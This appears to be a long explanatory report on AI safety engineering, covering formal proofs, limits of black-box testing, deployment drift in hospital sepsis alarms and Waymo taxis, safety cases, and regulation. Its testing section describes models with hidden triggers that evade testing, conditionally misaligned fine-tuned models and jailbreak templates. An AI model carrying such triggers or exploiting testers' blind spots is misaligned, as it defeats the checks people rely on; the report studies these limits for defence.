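People would still have to supervise how the system uses the predictor. Suppose the system publishes forecasts of whether a bank will collapse. A forecast of collapse may lead customers to withdraw their money and cause the collapse, while a reassuring forecast may also come true. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so the surrounding software has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues require every such choice to follow explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Even if the predictor has no goals, somebody has to write those criteria and check that the software follows them.

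### Proof against a specification

In 2024 a group that included Bengio proposed a framework called "guaranteed safe AI", in which developers would support their safety claims with mathematical proof. In this framework, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, assuming the world model is right.

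Suppose an AI system controls a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller. The specification allows at most 10 milligrams an hour. According to the world model, each stroke of the pump delivers 0.1 milligrams, and the pump's software permits no more than 100 strokes an hour:

100 × 0.1 = 10 milligrams

This proof covers every decision the AI could make, including ones no tester would think of. But if a nurse attaches a bag of double-strength painkiller, the patient could receive 20 milligrams an hour. The proof is still valid, but its world model describes a pump with a different bag. If the patient is a small child who cannot safely take 10 milligrams an hour, the specification is wrong even if the world model is accurate. The verifier cannot catch either mistake, because it checks the system only against the world model and specification that people supply.

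Both parts are much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, whose actions affect the world mostly through what people do with its answers. The Scientist AI could help with the world model, since it is meant to estimate the consequences of actions described in ordinary language. But Bengio and colleagues leave people to define the harm. They say a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

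Current formal work has made more progress on narrow properties of the software around a model. For example, *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a strict email policy that allows only text from trusted sources. Software can enforce this rule exactly because it depends on where the text came from, not on whether the text is true. The assistant can therefore still pass on a trusted colleague's mistake.

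Supporters of formal proof can fairly reply that a proof makes its assumptions visible, which helps people check them. The hospital could fit the pump with a scanner that reads the label on each bag and stops the pump if the strength is wrong. The proof would then cover one more kind of mistake, as long as the scanner works and the label is correct.

### What testing can rule out

Most claims about the safety of AI models rest on tests rather than proofs. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava's *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) examines what such tests can establish about a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a rare trigger.

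Suppose the trigger is present in 1 of every 100,000 inputs, and a developer runs 10,000 random tests. The probability of missing it every time is:

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905

The developer will see a perfect record about 90% of the time. They would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. A model that handled a million similar inputs a day would meet it about ten times daily.

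The problem is worse if the trigger is more common in use than in testing. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. For m random tests, he shows that no method of estimating the risk can guarantee an average error smaller than:

(δ × L ÷ 4) × (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is the trigger's frequency in testing and δ is its frequency in use. L is the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the trigger from the example above turns up in 10% of real inputs and always causes a failure, so that L is 1:

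(0.1 × 1 ÷ 4) × 0.905 ≈ 0.023

Suppose a safe model never fails and an unsafe one fails 10% of the time. Their test results would usually be identical, so any estimate of the failure rate must be wrong by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of them.

Choosing each test based on the model's earlier answers does not always help. If the triggers are scattered among the possible inputs without a pattern, 10,000 tests still have at most a 10% chance of hitting one. A trigger that works like a secret password could go undetected through any practical number of tests.

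These are worst cases, and Srivastava says they do not show that ordinary models have such triggers. Real triggers often follow a pattern that a good tester can guess. If the car's makers think of snow, they can test in it. If each test has an even chance of including the trigger, ten tests would all miss it only about once in a thousand times. Testers who can examine a model's internal workings may also learn things that its outputs do not show. A clean test record is therefore good evidence if the tests resemble the intended use, or if the testers know what to look for.

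Fine-tuning can create hidden triggers by accident. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made them misaligned, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repaired models did much better on standard tests, but GPT-4o still sometimes misbehaved when its instructions resembled those in the insecure-code training. A tester who knew the model's history could have looked for this trigger, but a company that received only the finished model and its test scores would have had little reason to.

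A test result may not even apply to another model made in the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compares 150 small models that differ in their training data or only in the random choices made during training. The researchers tried 91 templates for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and found the most effective template for each model. When they repeated pretraining on the same data with different random choices, the same template was most effective in only 27% of comparisons. When they repeated only the post-training, the figure was 67%. A developer who fixes one model's worst weakness and then trains a replacement from the same data will probably have to search for the replacement's worst weakness too.

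## What happens to an AI system's safety when its deployment conditions change?

An AI system can become unsafe without any change to the model, because its safety also depends on who uses it, what it can access and who responds to its output. A hospital alarm that is right half the time on one ward can be wrong more than nine times out of ten on another, with the same software and the same accuracy figures. A company that relies on test results therefore needs to know what conditions the tests assumed and have a way to notice when those conditions no longer hold.

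### What can change around a model

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages. Without altering the model, the hospital could:

- open the service to new users, such as teenagers
- change the case mix by sending it questions about cancer treatment as well as requests for appointments
- connect a new tool, such as the pharmacy's ordering system
- widen its permissions, so that it sends replies a nurse used to approve
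- rewrite the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each message
- cut the number of nurses who check the drafts.

A change in deployment conditions could lead to harm that the original tests did not cover. Protections can also disappear when another company builds a product on a model. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer's own app may have filters that are missing when other companies connect to the model directly. It also found that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance and misinformation.

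The supplier can change the model too. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many applications depend on another company's model, and the application's owner may have no say in changes to it. Even an improvement can cause trouble. For example, if the new version writes more convincingly, automation bias may lead the nurses to check its drafts less carefully.

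### Distribution shift

Distribution shift, the mismatch between original and real-world data that concerned Varshney, can take several forms. Call the model's inputs x and the outcome it predicts y. For a hospital model, x might be a patient's age, temperature and blood results, and y whether the patient has a particular illness. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* distinguishes two kinds of change over time, which in simplified notation are:

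Data drift: P_then(x) ≠ P_now(x)

Concept drift: P_then(y | x) ≠ P_now(y | x)

Data drift occurs when the mix of patients changes, perhaps because a nursing home has opened nearby. Concept drift occurs when patients with the same readings as before have different outcomes, perhaps because the hospital has changed how it treats them. A hospital can detect data drift from its incoming records, but it cannot detect concept drift until it learns what happened to the patients.

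The illness can also become rarer or more common. This change is easy to overlook because the model may be as good as before at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

### One alarm on two wards

Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it flags 85% of patients who have an illness. Its specificity is 90%, so it correctly stays silent for 90% of those who don't. On one ward the prevalence of the illness, or the share of patients who have it, is 10%. On another it is 1%. For every 1,000 patients, the average results are:

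| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the illness | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 85 | 8.5 |
| Patients missed | 15 | 1.5 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| All alarms | 175 | 107.5 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 49% | 8% |

The last row is the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms:

85 ÷ 175 = 0.49

8.5 ÷ 107.5 = 0.08

The alarm goes off less often on the second ward, but nurses there answer nearly 13 alarms for each patient who needs help, compared with about two on the first. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, finding one such patient takes about two hours instead of twenty minutes.

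Nurses who have just answered a dozen false alarms have good reason to expect another. If alert fatigue led them to ignore half of all alarms, they would respond to about 43% of the sick patients, even though the model still flagged 85% of them.

To make 49% of alarms true on the second ward, the alarm would need a specificity of about 99.1%. The hospital could get closer to this by raising the score at which the alarm sounds, but the alarm would then miss more sick patients.

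### The Epic sepsis model

In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity change along with prevalence. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

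These results were much worse than Epic's own, partly because the hospital was different and partly because Epic had defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A hospital reading a supplier's accuracy figure therefore needs to ask what the supplier counted as a case.

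The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Patient numbers fell by 35%, but daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

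Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy, but they noted that hospitals had designed their sepsis response mainly for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong treatment for a patient with a virus.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. For each system, they found the score threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

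| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score threshold | Specificity | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a larger share of MetroHealth's alarms were true because the model gave far fewer false ones there. No one could have predicted these results from prevalence alone. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in the more complex patients treated at specialist centres such as Michigan. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

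The model's performance also depends on how quickly a hospital completes blood tests, because it cannot give a reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before the model could help them, compared with 10% at Emory.

The researchers advise every hospital to validate the model locally. They also warn about the number of alerts, which depends on how a hospital counts them. Another evaluation, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, but only about 4% of individual alerts were true, a figure closer to what a nurse experiences.

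### Detecting drift early

Local validation shows how a model performs at a hospital at one time, so the hospital also needs to detect later changes. Measuring a fall in accuracy requires outcomes such as deaths, which take time to collect. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that does not need these outcomes. The study used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks.

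The monitor compares the model's predictions for the latest 14 days of patients with its predictions for earlier patients. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a shift, and the signal can trigger retraining on recent data. In a replay of records from 2019 and 2020, the monitor detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19. Retraining after such signals significantly improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

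Some of the harmful changes were mundane, and staff would have had trouble guessing which changes mattered. When doctors at one hospital began ordering different numbers of two common blood tests, the model became much worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test, the monitor found no shift.

This kind of monitor can miss pure concept drift. If the same sorts of patients keep arriving, the model will make the same sorts of predictions, even if a new treatment has made those predictions wrong. A hospital therefore still has to check outcomes, however late they become available.

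### The same advice for different people

A general-purpose assistant serves many kinds of people, and its advice may suit one user and harm another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured this for advice on health and money in *Safe for Whom?*. They wrote questions that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts, and put these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or finance invented users of low, medium and high vulnerability, considering factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness.

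Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated the same answers with and without a description of the user. The approximate scores were:

| What the judge knew about the user | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4 | 5 |
| High vulnerability | 3 | 3 |

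A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". All three assistants showed the same pattern.

Users might close the gap by telling the assistant about themselves, so the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question, such as the user's income or debts. With these facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but stayed about a point below the score from a judge who knew nothing about the users. It made no significant difference whether the researchers chose the facts professionals considered most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to mention, and the two lists were nearly the same.

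The exact scores are uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues invented the users and did not check the AI judge against human experts. The direction of the change in scores is more believable, because the judge had plainly relevant information the second time that it lacked the first time.

An average score can hide this problem. Suppose 80% of a service's users have low vulnerability and get advice rated 5.5, while the other 20% have high vulnerability and get advice rated 3:

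(0.8 × 5.5) + (0.2 × 3) = 5.0

The service would count as "safe" on average. If a debt charity then adopted the same assistant for clients who were nearly all highly vulnerable, the average would fall to about 3.

### Where a driverless car may drive

Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as certain types of road, speed limits and weather. Outside these conditions, the vehicle should stop safely or hand over to a person.

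A power cut in San Francisco showed how hard it is to list every condition that matters. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had prepared for dark signals. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

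The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Some invented figures show how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, they keep up easily. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour it holds 600 requests. The next car to ask would wait:

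600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

Doubling the number of requests turns a wait of seconds into one of many minutes.

Emergency services also had trouble reaching the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one emergency crew spent 53 minutes on hold. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand.

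Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account supports this view. The company had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The cars could still cross dark junctions, but a much larger fleet now depended on the same remote staff. Stopping to ask for confirmation is a sensible precaution for one car, but it can block ambulances when hundreds of cars do it at once.

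Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also removes some human checks. Whether it makes the cars safer depends on how often remote workers had prevented a mistake, which Waymo's account does not include. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead wants the government to require backup remote staff for emergencies.

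Waymo has since expanded to 15 American cities, where its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In November 2026, California banned the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that the company then stopped using interstate highways nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update. The freeway ban narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive. Such a restriction can reduce risk immediately, while engineers are still working on the software.

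### Is safety a property of the model?

In their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, such as phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or file, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. Only a model that refused to write any emails could be guaranteed never to help a phisher.

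Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites, for example, work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They accept that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. They think their argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly.

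Safety engineers argue that the protections needed to prevent accidents depend on where a system is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares a humanoid robot in a care home with the same robot in a factory. In the care home, it needs limits on its force because frail people may move unpredictably near it. In the factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they approach. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's view of whole systems to AI and reaches the same conclusion.

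The car industry's safety standard lets engineers analyse a part before they know how it will be used. But McDermid and colleagues say this is difficult even for an electric motor, because one car may have a motor for each wheel and another may have a single motor on the rear axle. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

Some properties of a model reduce harm in many settings, even if they cannot guarantee safety in any of them. Cullen O'Keefe makes this case in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, arguing that developers should sometimes intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it. *Position* (2026) proposes hard limits on what models can do that hold even when someone tries to get around them. Its methods include controlling the training data and adding safeguards after release. If a model never learned a dangerous technique, keeping that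 technique from criminals does not depend on the model's ability to identify them.

The hospital alarm example supports this reply. If engineers raised the alarm's specificity from 90% to 99% without losing sensitivity, the share of alarms that are true would rise from 49% to 90% on the first ward and from 8% to 46% on the second. The alarm would still be less trustworthy on the second ward, but it would improve on both. Epic's second sepsis model also outperformed the first at all four health systems, although local fine-tuning may explain part of the gain.

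AI agents weaken the phishing argument somewhat. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign can see the fake web page as well as the email, so it has more evidence that it should refuse. But a criminal can divide the work between several agents and show each only a harmless part. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a model cannot judge every use, but improvements that help wherever people use the model are still worth making.

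### Writing the conditions into a safety case

A safety case can deal with change by stating the conditions its argument depends on. Lee and colleagues recommend linking a safety case's claims to live measurements, so that people can update the case as the system changes.

For the hospital alarm, the claim might be that nurses can find most patients with the illness in time to treat them, without too many false alarms. The hospital could then list the conditions behind that claim, with figures such as these:

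| Condition | What the hospital monitors | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% of patients have the illness | Share of alarms that prove true | Below 30% in a month |
| Nurses answer within ten minutes | Response times | More than one alarm in ten answered late |
| The model is the version the hospital tested | Version number | Any update |
| Only adult general wards use the alarm | List of connected wards | A request to add another ward |

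The first trigger follows from the earlier calculation, in which about 31 of every 100 alarms would be true at 5% prevalence. If prevalence fell to 1%, only about 8 of the next 100 alarms would be true, and the hospital would soon notice the drop.

Missed patients are harder to monitor than false alarms because they set off no alarm, and a month of good figures for false alarms is little evidence about missed cases. Suppose 1% of patients have the illness and the alarm's sensitivity falls from 85% to 70%. The alarm would then miss an average of 3 patients per 1,000 instead of 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The hospital would have to examine the records of many thousands of patients to be confident that the alarm had got worse.

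An update needs its own test. The hospital could run the new version on current patients, recording its alarms without sending them to nurses, and switch only if it did at least as well as the old one. The supplier would have to keep the old version available. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers have traditionally examined updates less closely than the original decision to deploy. That habit is risky when an update can replace the whole model. Regulators also have their own rules on which changes need new approval.

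A review takes time, so the safety case should also specify who can suspend the system and what will replace it in the meantime. When Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, doctors and nurses could still use their own judgement to spot sepsis. That fallback weakens if a hospital cuts staff because it relies on the alerts, so the list of conditions should also include staffing.

Monitoring covers only the conditions someone thought to list. A company that tracked how well each car handled dark traffic signals could still overlook the number of simultaneous requests for help. It should therefore review the whole safety case at fixed dates and whenever its fleet grows substantially, even if every monitored figure looks normal.

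## How do laws and standards divide the work between design and supervision?

Most laws and standards require both safe design and supervision, and put design first. Makers have to remove or reduce the hazards they can, add safeguards against the rest, and only then rely on people to follow instructions or keep watch. The rules differ mainly in whether a better design allows less supervision. New American reactor rules permit this, while the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system, however well designed.

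### Three steps for machines

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machinery safety, sets out the order most clearly. Suppose a machine has a moving part that could crush a worker's hand against the frame. The designer works through three steps:

1. Inherently safe design: narrow the gap until no finger fits, or widen it until a hand can pass unharmed.
2. Safeguarding: fit a fixed guard, or a light beam that stops the machine when a hand breaks it.
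3. Information for use: warn users about whatever risk is left, with labels and a manual.

IDEC's *How to Reduce Risks*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that designers turn to guards only when the first step, inherently safe design, is impossible or does not reduce the risk enough. An earlier edition of the standard put design first because protection built into the machine is likely to keep working, whereas "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated" and users may not follow instructions (ISO, 2003).

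ISO's "inherently safe design" is a looser term than the IAEA's "inherent safety" because it includes reducing a risk as well as eliminating a hazard. For example, using a slower motor counts as inherently safe design, ISO's first step, even though the motor can still hurt someone.

Supervision comes after all three steps. Keyence's *3-step Method* quotes the standard's definition of protective measures, which separates the designer's measures from the user's. The user's measures include supervision, training and safe working procedures. A manufacturer therefore cannot leave off a guard and rely on a foreman to watch instead. ISO standards are voluntary, but EU machinery law imposes the same order on manufacturers.

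### Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies a similar order to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life and consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

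Article 14 requires providers to design each high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

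Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a supplement to good design. It directs oversight at risks, "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". If a provider knows of a feasible design fix, it may not rely on a reviewer instead.

A company could still use oversight to make up for a weak design. Suppose a recruitment system marks down people who have taken career breaks. The provider could stop the system from using employment dates, but argues that this would make its predictions much less accurate and so is not feasible. Instead, it relies on recruiters to override unfair scores. Each recruiter sees one applicant at a time and may never notice the pattern. The provider can point out that the recruiters have an override button and a warning about automation bias, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The mammogram study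 showed that even experts often accept wrong suggestions, so a warning is weak evidence that oversight works.

Regulators cannot yet enforce these duties. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies the technical standards before the duties begin.

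The AI Act will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission can instead add requirements for AI under the EU's machinery regulation, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes.

The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore halve the number of people checking an old system without bringing it under Article 9, because the design would not have changed. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline for complying.

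### Safer alternatives in American chemical plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants that could release dangerous chemicals into nearby communities. In 2024 it adopted a rule requiring many refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer alternatives. They had to consider inherent measures first, then passive, active and procedural ones, the same ranking Hendershot uses.

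Some plants, including those with a recent accident, also had to assess whether an inherently safer design was practicable. These plants had to adopt at least one passive measure or something equally protective, but the EPA did not require the inherently safer design.

The EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering its 2024 rule, and it proposed a replacement in February 2026, before many of the 2024 rule's deadlines had arrived. Under the proposal, existing refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to assess practicability or adopt a measure, according to Haynes Boone's *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules*. The law firm Williams Mullen explains that the duty to analyse alternatives would remain only for new processes in the programme's most strictly regulated class. In its *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026), Sidley expects a final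 rule to end up in court, as earlier versions have.

A good argument for concentrating on new plants is that changing a drawing costs far less than changing a working plant. But the large stocks of dangerous chemicals are in existing plants, and some of these can improve a great deal, as Dow's plant in Portugal did.

Critics of the 2024 rule also say it duplicates workplace safety rules. Those rules require companies to analyse the hazards of a process, but not to compare it with a safer one. A company can comply by adding alarms to a large tank without considering whether it needs the tank.

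### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now lets some reactor designs qualify for lighter rules on operators. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC finalised Part 53, new licensing rules for advanced reactors, in March 2026.

Part 53 introduces the "self-reliant-mitigation facility". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the applicant must show that the plant meets its safety criteria without relying on human action for "credited event mitigation". A safety analyst credits an action when the plant's safety case depends on it. For example, if the analysis assumes that an operator will open a valve within thirty minutes, that action is credited and the plant does not qualify.

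A plant that qualifies still has operators, but they can work under a general licence, which covers everyone who meets set conditions. Operators at other plants need individual licences. Part 53 also lets applicants for other advanced reactors base their staffing on an analysis of the plant. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that similar approaches would need exemptions under the older rules.

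This is a reasonable way to link design and supervision, because the company has to justify the lighter rules with evidence about named events. But a "self-reliant" plant need not be passive. The criterion concerns human action, so a plant might qualify even if it depends on an automatic scram, like the one the EBR-II staff used to protect against a sudden pump stop at full power.

People can also disable a system that can run without them. The operators at Fukushima's Unit 1 had stopped a working condenser, for sensible reasons, minutes before the tsunami. An applicant should therefore have to show what happens if operators do the wrong thing, as well as if they do nothing.

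### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The NRC and the EPA mostly regulate equipment that changes slowly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates software that manufacturers may want to retrain several times a year. A manufacturer can describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

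A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises as the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists on X-rays of adults, and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan might be:

- Change: retrain the model with images from the new scanner.
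- Method: test it on 2,000 images that it has not seen, and release it only if it finds at least 92% of fractures and correctly clears at least 88% of healthy wrists.
- Effects: retraining could make the model worse on old scanners, so the company must also test it on their images.

The company could then release the new version if it passed both tests. It could not use this plan to start selling the software for use on children, whose growing bones look different on an X-ray. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new submission.

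The FDA also expects a plan to cover how the maker will monitor updated software in use and respond if its performance falls. Such guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, but separate regulations require makers to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices. Those reports are a poor way to find missed fractures, because a patient sent home with a sore wrist may never learn that the software was wrong. To find them, the maker needs to compare a sample of the software's results with later diagnoses.

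A change plan covers only the maker's changes to the software. A hospital could start using the fracture software at night, when no radiologist is there to check it, and so remove the supervision without any change to the model or the plan.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah is testing a system that is meant to be supervised less as evidence builds up. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had approved a pilot by the start-up Nolla Health. Patients scan their faces from five angles and answer medical questions. The company's app then scores their acne, chooses a treatment and sends a prescription to a pharmacy.

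The app may choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). This list is the pilot's main design safeguard. It excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. As long as ordinary software enforces the list, the AI cannot prescribe that pill, however badly it misreads a face.

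The pilot also excludes patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems, as Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports. This protection is weaker than the list because it works only if patients answer correctly and the app acts on their answers.

Physicians supervise in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
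| 2 | Next 400 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | All later patients | A physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | None stated |

890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly samples in the last stage, but the company's announcement, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), describes a monthly sample.

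To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and its physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a case it should pass to a physician because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

In stage 2, a wrong prescription can reach a patient before any physician sees it. The state therefore needs good evidence that the AI turns away people it should not treat, and a hundred patients may provide very little. Suppose five of them have a condition that rules out treatment, and the AI stops all five. An AI that caught only 55% of such patients would still have about a 5% chance of this perfect score:

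0.55^5 ≈ 0.05

Test cases would be more informative. If the company gave the AI 300 cases that it should refuse and it refused them all, the state could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The state should ask how many of those cases called for a refusal.

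The agreement figure could also mislead, because physicians who see the AI's choice first may go along with it. They should choose a treatment before seeing it. The state should also count harmful disagreements separately, since two physicians might reasonably prefer different creams. In another Utah pilot, where an AI renews existing prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

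In stage 3, no physician will look at most prescriptions unless something goes wrong. Even if 500 patients had been treated without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 0.6%, or 60 patients in every 10,000. What doctors already know about the drugs is better evidence. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who notices them can stop using the cream and message a physician. Restricting the AI to mild drugs therefore gives its supervisors a longer grace period, which makes a monthly check more defensible.

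That reasoning does not cover a patient whose rash is not acne. They may use the wrong cream for months without a side effect to report. Before moving to stage 3, the state should ask Nolla to follow up with patients who do not improve and have a dermatologist examine some of them in person.

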